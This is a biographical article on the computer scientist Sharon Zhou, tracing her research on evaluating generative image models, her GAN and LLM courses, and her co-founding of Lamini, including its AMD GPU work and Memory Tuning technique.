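# Sharon Zhou: from Stanford research on generative models to Lamini and AMD

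## Harvard, Google and the Stanford doctorate (to 2021)

Sharon Zhou is an American computer scientist, teacher and executive who works on generative AI, which produces new text, images and code. She studied classics and computer science at Harvard, earned a doctorate at Stanford, co-founded the language-model company Lamini in 2022 and moved to the chipmaker AMD in 2025. The technical publisher O'Reilly lists her as AMD's vice president of AI, leading research and education. Her career is of interest partly because it followed the field's path over a decade, from image generators to language models to the software that runs them on chips, and partly because she kept returning to the practical problem of how to tell whether a model's output is any good. Much of what is in print about her comes from biographies that she or her employers supplied. University records and papers are more reliable,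 and they do not always match the biographies.

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as pictures or sentences. Zhou's doctoral work dealt largely with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. A generator makes images, a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A large language model (LLM) learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a company's own documents. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

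### Latin and computers at Harvard

In *Sharon Zhou* (2021), a first-person profile published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Zhou recalled that her "first love was grammar" and that she went to Harvard to study classics. She also wanted something quantitative. Programming seemed to her like another language to learn, but it did not fully hold her interest until she took a course on user experience, the study of how people interact with products. High school friends had made fun of her for breaking phones, but on the first day of the course the professor said that it is never the user's fault. Zhou concluded that she could design systems that "didn't make people feel stupid".

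She then combined the two subjects. Harvard's classics department, in *Sharon Zhou named one of MIT Tech Review's "35 Innovators Under 35"* (2022), calls her its "first ever joint concentrator in Classics and Computer Science" (a concentration is Harvard's term for a major). Zhou describes the degree as a "double major", the first of its kind at the university, and a speaker agency's biography, *Sharon Zhou*, describes her as the first person to major in the two subjects there. The department's wording is the safest because the department ran half of the degree. For her senior thesis she built Ingenium, an app for learning Latin, and she graduated in 2015.

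### Tamr, Google and a blurred start at Stanford

The dates for the next few years come from a weak source, Stackforce's *Sharon Zhou, PhD*, a career profile that reads like a copy of her LinkedIn page, with dates that seem to be rounded to the year. It lists her as a product manager from 2015 to 2016 at Tamr, a startup whose software works out which fields in different databases hold the same kind of information. For 2017 to 2018, it lists her as a machine learning product manager in Google's cloud division. TWIML AI's *Sharon Zhou*, a biography from her doctoral years, is vaguer, mentioning product work at Google "and a few startups".

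Zhou said she left Google because people there "didn't seem hungry enough" and were not pushing toward anything novel, and she told Stanford HAI that this was why she applied to the doctoral program. Her Stackforce profile lists her as a research assistant at Stanford from 2016 and a doctoral student from 2017, with a note under the Google job that she was also a researcher at Stanford at the time. The job and the move to Stanford probably overlapped, though O'Reilly places Google before the doctorate.

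Both of these overlapping roles influenced her later work. As a research assistant she worked on crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small tasks for many people online. At Google she learned about computer vision from the group around Fei-Fei Li, who later co-authored Zhou's best-known doctoral paper.

### Why generated images are hard to grade

According to biographies, Zhou's adviser was Andrew Ng, the machine learning researcher who co-founded the teaching platform Coursera, and the co-adviser was the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon. Stanford's catalog record for Zhou's dissertation, *On the evaluation of deep generative models* (2021), lists both as degree supervisors without ranking them. Michael Bernstein, who studies how people interact with computers, sat on the committee.

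The dissertation starts from the observation that researchers use measurements to guide their work. They can test a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs by setting aside some labeled photographs and counting its mistakes. But a generator that invents a face has no correct answer to match, and different kinds of generator don't share inner workings that researchers could inspect in the same way. Researchers therefore grade samples of the output, usually with another trained model, which introduces its own biases, and the grades are unstable unless the sample is large. Zhou worried that a field in this position cannot tell how fast it is improving. She later told MIT Technology Review, in *Sharon Zhou* (2022), that generative models are among the most capable AI systems and the ones whose capabilities people understand least.

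The usual measure at the time was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and compare the statistics of the two sets of results. A smaller distance is better. In the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2021) writes that FID agrees well with human inspection but usually needs more than 50,000 images, can mislead on pictures unlike those in ImageNet, and combines quality and variety into one number.

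### HYPE: asking people, under controlled conditions

In *HYPE* (2019), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues tried to standardize how people evaluate generated images. Researchers already asked people for their opinions of such images, but each team did so in its own way, and small changes in the task could change the result. HYPE, short for Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation, was meant to be a single procedure that gave the same result when repeated. It has a timed version and an untimed one.

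For the timed version, the group took a method from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, see one image at a time and judge whether it is real or fake; half are real. The first image stays on the screen for 500 milliseconds, immediately followed by four frames of visual noise, 30 milliseconds each, so that no afterimage lingers. The program shortens the exposure as long as the worker keeps answering correctly and lengthens it after errors, always staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Over 150 images, the exposure should settle near the point where the worker is right about three times in four. Each worker completes three such blocks, and the score is the average of the most common exposure time in each. A score of 500 milliseconds means that people need at least half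 a second to tell the generator's pictures from photographs.

In the untimed version, each worker sees 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the percentage of the 100 that the worker gets wrong. At 50%, workers do no better than random guessing. A score above 50% means that the generated images look more real to people than the real ones do.

Before either test, workers had to pass a screening round by correctly identifying at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the fake ones. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in a thousand tries. The threshold affects the scores, because workers who were better at spotting fakes would give the same generator a lower score. The researchers recruited 930 people in all, 30 for each run.

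The main experiment compared four GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, cropped here to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Generator | Timed score | Untimed score | Errors on fake faces | Errors on real faces | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 67.7 |
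| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 43.6 |

StyleGAN's score of 50.7% means that the average worker made about 51 mistakes in 100 judgments, accepting 62.2% of the 50 generated faces (about 31) as real and rejecting 39.3% of the 50 real photographs (about 20) as fake. The margin of error runs from 48.2% to 53.1%, so the result is what one would expect if people could not tell the difference. As the fakes get better, people also lose confidence in the genuine pictures, and their errors on those count toward the score.

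The best score fell to 27.6% when the group tested StyleGAN on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 64-pixel thumbnails. BigGAN, another of the six GANs in the paper, scored lower still on objects, reaching about 20% on lemons and about 2% on baseball players. The timed and untimed tests ranked the face generators in the same order, except that the timed test could not separate BEGAN from WGAN-GP because workers spotted fakes from both at the shortest exposure the software allowed.

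In the last column of the table, StyleGAN has the worst FID of the four, although people found it the most convincing. Over all six combinations of face generator and settings, Zhou and colleagues found practically no correlation between FID and human judgment (−0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement). This result calls for caution, because six data points are few and because the group had sampled StyleGAN with the "truncation trick", which keeps the generator close to its typical output and so gives up variety for quality. On the larger faces, truncation raised the human score from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. FID penalizes a loss of variety, which a person judging one face at a time can hardly notice. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the two measures capture different things, and Zhou and colleagues present HYPE as a complement to automatic metrics.

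Human testing has long been criticized for its cost, which the group had reduced considerably. At about $12 an hour, 30 workers made $360 in total for a timed run, which took each of them an hour, and $60 for an untimed one, which took ten minutes. That is cheap for grading a finished model but ill-suited to daily development, where a team may want to compare dozens of versions. Borji makes the same point about manual inspection in general, and adds that results are often hard to reproduce between papers because the fees, the interface and the time allowed all differ. HYPE solves the reproducibility problem if everyone uses it. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), Zhou's co-authors Krishna and Gordon, with colleagues, described crowdsourcing as too expensive for many industry-size datasets, but held that only people's judgments can settle how real a generated image looks.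 Public leaderboards now commonly rank image generators by having visitors choose between two images made from the same written request and converting their votes into ratings.

### Flooded streets, the shape of data and medical images

Within months, Zhou ran into the cost problem herself. With Alexandra Luccioni, Yoshua Bengio and others at the Montreal institute Mila, she worked on a generator that takes a photograph of a street and shows it flooded, to make climate change feel more personal. The model could show the same street in many styles of flood, and the team wanted to know which looked most real. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (Zhou, Luccioni and colleagues, 2019) adapted HYPE to measure this, using 25 photographs in 20 styles each. No worker could see the same street twice, because the repetition would have revealed that the images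 were generated, so the test needed more people. The paper calls the procedure "expensive and time-consuming" and tests eight automatic substitutes. The best, a version of FID that uses an earlier layer of the Inception network, had a correlation of 0.433 with the human scores, against 0.407 for ordinary FID, and the margins of error overlapped. The team concluded that none of the eight was good enough to use alone. For *ClimateGAN* (2021), a later flood-image system, the developers split the task and evaluated one part without asking people to judge realism. They labeled 180 street photographs by hand, pixel by pixel, to check whether the software put the water in plausible places.

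In her dissertation, Zhou tried to measure disentanglement as well as realism. A generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and researchers call it disentangled if each number controls only one feature, so that a user can turn a face to the left without also changing the hair. Earlier tests mostly required training an extra model or suited only one dataset. In *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology*, Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues (2020) instead looked at the shape formed by all the images that a generator can make.

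Their example is a hollow cylinder, on which every point has an angle and a height. Points at the same angle form a line, while points at the same height form a circle, which has a hole in it. In a disentangled generator, fixing one input leaves the same kind of shape whatever the value. If a single input mixes angle and height, the shape changes from one value to the next. The method therefore fixes each input at many values in turn, generates images, and uses persistent homology to record the holes that appear and vanish as it joins points farther and farther apart. It then scores how similar the results are. A generator whose inputs all did the same trivial thing would pass this test, so the group also required that different clusters of inputs give different shapes.

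The method's rankings were similar to those of existing metrics across ten models and three datasets. Its main advantage is convenience, since there is no extra model to train. However, it uses VGG16, an existing image classifier, to turn complex images into points, so it keeps some of the reliance on outside models that the dissertation criticizes.

Zhou's more applied papers were in medicine. Looking for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on a stained slide is slow and imprecise. Zhou, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning assistance for the histopathologic diagnosis of Helicobacter pylori*, built a program to help and tested how it affected pathologists' performance, which few earlier studies had done. Zhou was also fifth of thirteen authors on *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020), a dataset for testing whether diagnostic models still work on phone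 photographs of chest X-rays. Many clinics still use X-ray film, and doctors photograph it with a phone to get a second opinion, but most diagnostic software was trained on clean digital files. The team set a phone on a tripod in front of a monitor and photographed 10,507 chest X-rays from 3,000 patients, changing the room lights, the blinds and the camera position between batches. They also added artificial glare, tilt and screen patterns to digital copies of the same X-rays.

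*Data augmentation with Mobius transformations* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses a shortage of training images, a common problem in medicine, by warping existing images to create more. A Möbius transformation treats each pixel's position as a complex number *z* and moves it to (*az* + *b*)/(*cz* + *d*). This changes perspective, orientation and scale but preserves local angles, so a warped picture of a dog is still recognizably a dog. Models trained with these warped copies performed better on new images than models trained with standard cropping and flipping, especially when data were scarce.

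### Protest photographs, and who stays in AI

In the summer of 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States, Stanford researchers released a tool that hides demonstrators' faces in photographs. As The Next Web's *This AI uses emoji to protect BLM protestors from facial recognition* (2020) describes, users tweeted a photograph at an account named BLMPrivacyBot or uploaded it to a website, and the software covered every face with a raised-fist emoji. The team had trained it on crowd-counting pictures containing about 1.2 million people, and it detected faces without identifying them. The developers chose to cover faces because software can sometimes undo blurring. That reasoning still holds, as Tech Policy Press explains in *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now*, because newer image generators learn by removing noise, and blur is a predictable kind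 of noise. But clothing or a second, uncovered photograph could still identify a person, and users had to send the original picture over the internet.

The Next Web does not name Zhou, but she told Stanford HAI in January 2021 that she had led the ad hoc team behind a "Black Lives Matter Privacy Tool", and that nobody had supported it. Offering the tool as an example, she said that work in AI does not have to mean surveillance or something "dystopian down the road", and that one can use the same technology against itself. The tool fits that description because it finds faces, which is also the first step in recognizing them.

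Her other example was health care, where generative models might create additional data on rare cancers and ethnic minorities, which real datasets underrepresent. This is harder than the protest tool because a model that has seen few such patients has little to learn from, and somebody has to check that the invented ones are medically plausible. Borji remarks that doctors, not Mechanical Turk workers, would have to judge generated X-rays, which rules out the cheap crowd workers HYPE depends on.

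Zhou worried most about who would be left to do such work. She said that people who care "are leaving the field" and that many of those in it "like machines more than humans", which affects what they create. She gave no figures, and the remark is best read as one doctoral student's impression of the people around her. She wanted specialists to stop working in isolation and learn to speak each other's languages, because none of them would solve society's hardest problems alone.

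## Teaching, a Stanford research group and public recognition (2020 to 2026)

Zhou was teaching people from outside the field before she finished her doctorate. On September 30, 2020, DeepLearning.AI, the online education company that Andrew Ng founded, launched a three-part course on GANs with Zhou as lead instructor. *GAN Special Issue!* (2020), an issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch, announced the course, which students took on Coursera. Her co-instructors were Eda Zhou and Eric Zelikman, who also worked with her on the paper about the shape of generated data.

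### What the GAN courses taught

In an interview about Coursera's *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) Specialization from DeepLearning.AI*, Zhou recalled being "mesmerized" by the first GAN pictures she saw while scanning new papers. Learning how GANs worked was less enjoyable, because she had to piece the material together from scattered, dense papers. She wanted to make the course she wished she'd had when she started.

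The three parts take about 85 hours in total, according to Coursera's page for the series, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) Specialization*. In the first, students build a simple GAN in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. They then build one with convolutional layers, which work much better on images because they detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image. Finally, they build a conditional GAN, which takes a label along with its random input so that the user can choose what kind of image it generates.

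The second part covers evaluation, Zhou's own research subject. Students compare GANs with other generative models, compute FID, look for bias in a generator and implement the techniques behind StyleGAN. Zhou's HYPE study had raised doubts about FID a year earlier, but anyone reading the literature still needed to understand it. She told Coursera that evaluation is also about "how you define 'good'", and that she had deliberately put the discussion of bias among the technical lessons because, without ethics in AI, some people might never enter the field and others might be pushed out. She took much the same concern to Stanford HAI a few months later.

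In the third part, students apply GANs to practical problems. They build Pix2Pix, which learns from matched pairs of images to turn one kind of image into another, such as a satellite photograph into a street map. They also build CycleGAN, which does the same without matched pairs, and study how generated data can enlarge a small dataset or replace private records.

Whether generated data is worth having depends partly on its price. At an online panel on launch day, Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, described one application at Apple in which a generated training example was worth a fifth as much as a real one but cost far less than a fifth as much to make. Ng reported this in The Batch's *Introducing the Generative Adversarial Networks Specialization*. If a generated example cost a tenth as much, for instance, the price of one real example would buy ten generated ones, together worth two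 real ones. Ng gave no details of how Apple had measured the one-fifth figure.

Zhou named three groups of intended students: technical people such as software engineers, business people such as product managers and investors, and artists and other content creators. She also hoped for doctors, historians and biologists, and mentioned a GAN that had made lifelike portraits of Roman emperors, which pleased her as a former classicist. Students needed some Python and the basics of deep learning. According to the official description, reproduced in Scrapbox's *Apply Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, they did not need "prior familiarity with advanced math". They could work at their own pace and did not have to be enrolled at a university. It is unclear how many artists or doctors enrolled, because Coursera's public counts do not separate students by occupation.

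### The same lessons at Stanford, and a group of 50

Stanford students used the same material. Stanford University's *CS236G Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, the website of a course that ran in the winter quarter of 2020–21, directs them to Coursera for video lectures, quizzes and programming assignments. The class met on Zoom twice a week at 8 p.m. Students spent most of the first four weeks on Coursera work, then had a session on reading research papers, a midterm and a workshop for the final project. Drew Hudson gave a guest talk on GANformer, a new kind of GAN that Hudson had co-developed, and later sessions covered disentanglement and the BigGAN generator.

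The project counted for 60% of the grade, the programming assignments for 35% and the midterm for 5%. Students could earn extra credit by submitting memes, including ones made by a GAN. Online learners could do much of the same practical work, but not the substantial, original project, which Stanford students did with staff available to help. Unlike the online version, the Stanford course also required probability and linear algebra.

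The podcast directory Metacast credits Zhou with creating and teaching the course, and the code for the course website is in her GitHub account. According to O'Reilly's biography, she taught it as an adjunct (part-time) faculty member. The winter 2021 class seems to have come before that position, since Zhou was still a doctoral student when it began.

The adjunct post is hard to date. FounderLodge's *Lamini raises 25000000 Seed* (2024), a funding notice that includes a copy of Zhou's LinkedIn profile, places her on Stanford's computer science faculty "before Lamini", which she co-founded in 2022. A speaker biography from the conference organizer AI Council describes her as running Lamini while still serving on the faculty. She most likely took the post around the end of her doctorate in 2021 and held it for about a year, perhaps keeping the title for a while after starting the company.

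The size of the research group is similarly hard to confirm. In the LinkedIn copy, Zhou writes that she led "50+ students", while O'Reilly describes a "50-person AI research group". Both accounts probably come from Zhou, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Her word "students" is more informative because it suggests people working on projects alongside their degrees rather than 50 paid researchers in a laboratory.

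### From making images to adapting language models

At the 2020 launch, Ng predicted that GANs would transform photo editing, special effects and industrial design. Generative models did change photo editing and effects, but most of that change came from diffusion models rather than GANs. Zhou's next subject was how diffusion models work. During training, a program adds noise to a picture and the network learns to predict what was added. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Because it doesn't train against a second network, training is steadier than with a GAN, although making an image takes many steps instead of one.

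Her course on fine-tuning LLMs moved from images to text. Students in the GAN series train their own generator, but in this course they start with an existing model. Hardly anyone outside a large company can afford to train a capable language model from scratch, so adapting one is the more useful skill.

The course page for *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications* describes this approach in more detail. Zhou made the one-hour course with Amit Sangani, a senior director at Meta, while she was chief executive of Lamini. It uses Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, so it was made between then and her move to AMD in June 2025. Students build a program that turns a question in plain English into SQL, the language used to query most databases. They begin by getting the program to hallucinate, or present something false as fact. For example, its query might refer to a column that the database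 does not have.

Students first build a way to score the program, then try the simpler fixes, rewording the instructions and having the model check its own answer. Only then do they fine-tune the model. They generate training examples, vary them, filter out the bad ones, then train and test again. One of the methods is LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. According to the course page, this kind of method cuts training time a hundredfold, and Lamini's own technique, Memory Tuning, cuts it further. The instructors' employers made both the technique and the model, so the course also introduced students to their products.

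SQL suits a lesson on accuracy because a query can be run and its result compared with the correct one, even when there are several ways to write it. Generated faces can't be checked this way, so Zhou's move to language models gave her students some tasks that are much easier to grade, though most of what people ask a chatbot to write has no correct answer to compare against.

By 2025, when O'Reilly's biography was written, Zhou had joined AMD and was teaching *Intro to Post-Training: Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Post-training is all the training a model gets after its first, general round. In fine-tuning, the model usually imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and is rewarded based on how good they are. Whoever designs the reward has to decide what counts as a good answer, and a badly chosen reward will make the model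 better at the wrong thing. The course accompanied a book, *AI Post-training*, which O'Reilly then listed as forthcoming. Zhou was also making courses with Harvard for professionals.

### A quarter of a million learners, or millions

The claimed size of her audience grew over the same years. The table compares these claims with Coursera's figures, which come from a Black Friday sale page that doesn't give the year. The most recent claim comes from a biography for the 2026 event of HumanX, a technology conference.

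| Source | Audience | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| FounderLodge | "quarter million" | People taught generative AI on Coursera |
| AI Council | Over a million | Students of her generative AI courses |
| O'Reilly | Millions | Developers and executives reached through courses and about 50 talks in 2024 |
| HumanX | Millions | Developers and executives reached through courses on Coursera |
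| Coursera's GAN series page | 138,546 | Learners in all six of her courses there |
| Coursera's GAN series page | 48,700 | Enrollments in the GAN series |

Coursera's total of 138,546 is little more than half of the quarter million, and it may count some people more than once. The second GAN course, *Build Better Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, had 34,262 enrollments, according to its page. If Coursera adds up the enrollments in each course, a student who took all three GAN courses counts three times, and the number of separate people is below 138,546. Enrolling also doesn't commit a student to finishing, and neither page gives the number who finished.

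The course reseller RiseUpp gives inconsistent enrollment figures for Zhou's courses. Its biography of her credits the GAN class alone with more than 250,000 students, about five times Coursera's figure for the series, but the same page lists her total as 100,619.

A million is possible if it includes other platforms. Coursera's count would not include students who take DeepLearning.AI's short courses on its own website, such as the one on accuracy, which was free for a time. But that course's page lists no enrollment figure, so outsiders cannot check. "Millions" is even vaguer. In O'Reilly's version it follows a mention of some 50 talks, so it could include conference audiences and people who watched recordings. The HumanX version omits the talks and attributes the whole audience to Coursera, where even two million would be more than 14 times the platform's own total. It is safest to say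 that Zhou's Coursera courses had drawn well over 100,000 enrollments, with an unknown number of learners elsewhere.

### Awards and lists

Zhou's biographies usually mention three honors, only one of which went to her personally. In June 2022, MIT Technology Review named her to its annual list of 35 Innovators Under 35, as one of nine people in the AI and robots category. The magazine's editors and a panel of 31 expert judges chose from more than 600 nominees (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Zhou was 29, and the list gives her affiliation as Stanford.

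MIT Technology Review honored Zhou for her work on benchmarks for generative models. Its profile begins with the harm these models had already done through deepfakes, fake news articles and abusive chatbots. Zhou wanted benchmarks to cover safety as well as the pace of progress, and the magazine quotes her asking, "is it safe, and to what extent can it be deployed?" Her published tests mainly measure how real an image looks and how well a user can control it. They are relevant to deepfakes, since a fake that nobody can spot is more dangerous. But they do not measure whether a model is safe to release, so the honor was partly for the direction of her research.

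The other two went to Lamini. On July 10, 2024, at its conference in San Francisco, the technology news site VentureBeat named Lamini the Most Promising Generative AI Startup, and Zhou's co-founder Greg Diamos accepted the award. VentureBeat (2024) was looking for an innovative application and high growth potential, and limited the category to companies that had raised less than $30 million. It chose nominees and winners based on its own news coverage and the advice of a five-member committee from Databricks, Amazon's cloud division, Autodesk, Capital One and MIT.

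Lamini beat four other finalists, including the far better known image generator Midjourney. VentureBeat disclosed that a committee member had co-founded another finalist, DataCebo. The citation mentions Lamini's recent announcement that its fine-tuning reduced hallucinations by 90%. VentureBeat did not describe any test of that figure, which came from the company, so the award is better evidence of Lamini's reputation in the industry than of how well its method worked.

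The third honor is a place among the Forbes Cloud 100 Rising Stars, a yearly list of 20 young cloud-software companies. O'Reilly and HumanX both credit Lamini with it but give no year. Benedicto (2023) explains in *Cloud 100 Rising Stars 2023* that Forbes compiles the list with two venture capital firms, Bessemer Venture Partners and Salesforce Ventures, and considers finances, growth, marketing, leadership and culture. Companies can nominate themselves, and both firms are in the business of investing in such companies.

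Lamini is not among the 20 companies that Benedicto names for 2023. The most likely year is 2024. A press release by one of that year's winners, Tennr (2024), gives the funding limit as $25 million, the same amount that FounderLodge reports for Lamini in May 2024. Zhou had left for AMD by the middle of 2025. The listing is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from biographies and not from Forbes.

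## Lamini: custom language models on AMD chips (2022 to 2025)

Zhou and Greg Diamos founded Lamini in Palo Alto, California, in 2022. Zhou wrote on her LinkedIn profile, which FounderLodge copied, that this was "just months before ChatGPT came out". The company sold software that let businesses fine-tune a language model on their own data and run it on machines they controlled.

*Greg Diamos*, a speaker biography from MWC Barcelona, lists Diamos's doctorate from Georgia Tech and his work at both Nvidia and AMD. At Nvidia he was a software architect for CUDA, the platform for programming the company's GPUs, and at AMD he was a fellow, a senior technical rank. At the Chinese internet company Baidu he worked on scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. He also co-founded MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI systems.

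### Why a company would want its own model

Lamini launched its first product in April 2023, aiming to make fine-tuning a language model as easy as writing a prompt for any developer, not just machine learning specialists. According to Lamini, rewording a prompt takes seconds, but the gains level off within hours, and only a little of a company's data fits into a prompt. Fine-tuning can use far more data, but each attempt could take months because teams struggled to find out why a tuned model had failed.

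The first release dealt with the shortage of training examples. A customer wrote roughly 100 instructions with answers. One open model then generated similar instructions and a second answered them, producing more than 50,000 pairs. Some were poor, so Lamini filtered a set of 70,000 pairs down to 37,000 and trained a demonstration model on those. Lamini chose open models partly because OpenAI's license restricted using generated data commercially to train models similar to ChatGPT.

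In Lamini's September 2023 announcement, Zhou said that "every enterprise should be able to own LLM IP" and compared a language model to the other software that a company owns. In *Using Lamini to train your own LLM on your Databricks data*, Zhou (2023) promised that customers could answer their own questions from all of a company's documentation, and that developers with an AI assistant would build features ten times faster. The fitness company iFIT, which owns NordicTrack, was an early customer. Its technology chief, Chase Brammer, said that a public model was not enough for its AI coach because iFIT wanted to adapt a model to its customers' data while keeping that data private.

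### Why AMD, and what "parity" meant

A GPU needs software that turns a model's operations, mostly multiplications of large matrices, into instructions for the chip. CUDA does this for Nvidia's GPUs, and ROCm does it for AMD's. Most AI developers write in PyTorch and rarely use either platform directly, but they depend on the platform's libraries being fast and correct. CUDA had far more users, which gave developers a reason to stay with Nvidia even when AMD's chips had comparable specifications.

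In 2023, Nvidia's chips were hard to get, and Lamini put the wait for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip, at 52 weeks. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Friendly AI LLM Developer Jokes About Nvidia GPU Shortages* describes a video in which Zhou looks for GPUs in a kitchen oven, finds that they need another 52 weeks, and goes outside and takes a finished AMD chip off the barbecue.

She posted it on September 26, 2023, the day Lamini revealed that it had been running on more than 100 AMD Instinct GPUs. Lamini also began selling access to the GPUs, in the cloud or on a customer's premises, as the "LLM Superstation". Diamos said that AMD's MI250 had 128 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to run bigger models with simpler software than a cluster of Nvidia A100s would need. He also said that "using Lamini software, ROCm has achieved software parity with CUDA for LLMs."

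The first three words of that sentence limit the claim to ROCm with Lamini's own code on top. CRN's version, in *LLM Startup Embraces AMD GPUs, Says ROCm Has 'Parity' With Nvidia's CUDA*, omits them. Lamini's published measurements showed that a smaller AMD chip, the MI210, reached 89% of its theoretical top speed in matrix multiplication and 70% in copying data. They included no Nvidia chip for comparison and did not test parity in either sense.

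MosaicML, a startup that trained models for other companies, had made such a comparison in June 2023. Venigalla, in *Training LLMs with AMD MI250 GPUs and MosaicML*, reported that training ran on the MI250 without code changes. According to TechSpot's *AMD AI chips are nearly as fast as Nvidia's, MosaicML says*, the AMD chip processed data at 80% of the speed of the 40-gigabyte A100 and 73% of that of the larger version. Silicon UK's *Research Finds AMD AI Chip Rivals Nvidia Dominance* noted that MosaicML said AMD had not paid for the test, though MosaicML did want more chip suppliers to choose from. The result supports parity in that the same program runs on both chips, but not in speed.

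The research firm SemiAnalysis was more critical after spending five months testing AMD's next chip, the MI300X. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, found so many bugs in AMD's public software that training a model without special help was impossible. They encountered no Nvidia bugs. In matrix multiplication at the usual 16-bit precision, the MI300X managed about 620 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 1,307, while Nvidia's H100 managed about 720 out of 989. AMD's chip was therefore 14% slower, even with a custom software package from an AMD engineer. Because of one bug, the matrix multiplication command that most PyTorch users rely on called the slower of AMD's two libraries.

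These tests used a later chip and general-purpose training, so they do not disprove what Diamos said about Lamini's own software on the MI250. They do show that, more than a year after the announcement, an ordinary developer could not expect the same experience from ROCm. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that results for running finished models varied by task. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis had raised AMD's chance of catching up from zero to "great", but *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) still found AMD's automated testing well behind Nvidia's.

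### $25 million, some of it from AMD

On May 2, 2024, Lamini announced that it had raised $25 million over two rounds. First Round Capital led the first and Amplify Partners the second. Individual investors included Andrew Ng, Zhou's doctoral adviser; Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI; Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH; and Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive the following year.

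AMD's venture arm also invested in Lamini. AMD was already Lamini's chip supplier and its customer, using the platform to fine-tune models on its own code. AMD also printed Diamos's parity quotation in a brochure for ROCm 6. Both companies stood to gain if buyers believed the parity claim, though this doesn't make it false. In 2023 Lamini had advertised itself as the only platform to run solely on AMD's GPUs, but by the time of the funding announcement customers could use either brand.

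### How Memory Tuning works

Lamini introduced its best-known technique in June 2024 to reduce hallucinations. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when that probability is 100%.

General training usually passes over the data once and ends with a loss well above zero. Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) give a final loss of about 1.75 for one version of Meta's Llama 2 in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% for the correct token. That is enough for fluent prose, where several words would do, but a revenue figure or a product code has only one right answer, and the model may spread its probability over several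 similar ones.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Lamini argued that this raises the probability of the right answer but also of the wrong answers that resemble it. Memory Tuning instead trains the model on chosen facts until the loss is almost zero. It trains only small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, rather than the whole model. Lamini's experiments used adapters of rank 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million in total, an adapter of that rank has about 262,000 weights.

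The full system has many adapters and works as follows:

1. Lamini takes an open model, such as Llama 3, and freezes its weights.
2. It adds up to a million adapters and an index with an entry for each, in a form that the software can compare with a question.
3. One pass over the data teaches the system which adapters to select for which question. Lamini then freezes this selection step, so that the same fact always goes to the same adapters.
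4. For each training question, the system selects a few adapters, for example 32 out of a million, and trains only those until they reproduce the answer.
5. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant adapters in the index and merges them into the model, which then answers.

Lamini called the result a Mixture of Memory Experts. The system uses only a few adapters at a time, so adding more facts should not slow each answer. The company recommended settings smaller than a million adapters to its customers. For 10,000 facts, its documentation page *Memory Tuning* suggests an index of at most 65,536 entries.

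### Teaching a model random strings

Zhou is the eleventh of twelve authors on the 2024 paper, and Diamos is the last. The paper tests whether a language model has room for so many exact facts. Li and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch common misconceptions, and replaced the answers with random strings of 32 characters. A model cannot infer a random string from its other training data, so it has to memorize it. The team then trained adapters on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, for 100 passes over the data.

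The loss fell almost to zero, much as it did when the team trained the model on the real answers. They had expected that memorizing nonsense would damage the model's other knowledge, but its answers to unrelated questions hardly changed. It still answered correctly that cats should drink water and that all mammals are vertebrates. Training with the Mixture of Memory Experts reached near-zero loss just as quickly.

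Li and colleagues argue that a model has enough capacity to store facts exactly, and gets them wrong because training stops too early. They conclude that hallucinations are not a necessary consequence of creativity. They add that ordinary benchmarks cannot detect the problem, because a model scores about the same whether it recalls all of the chosen facts or none.

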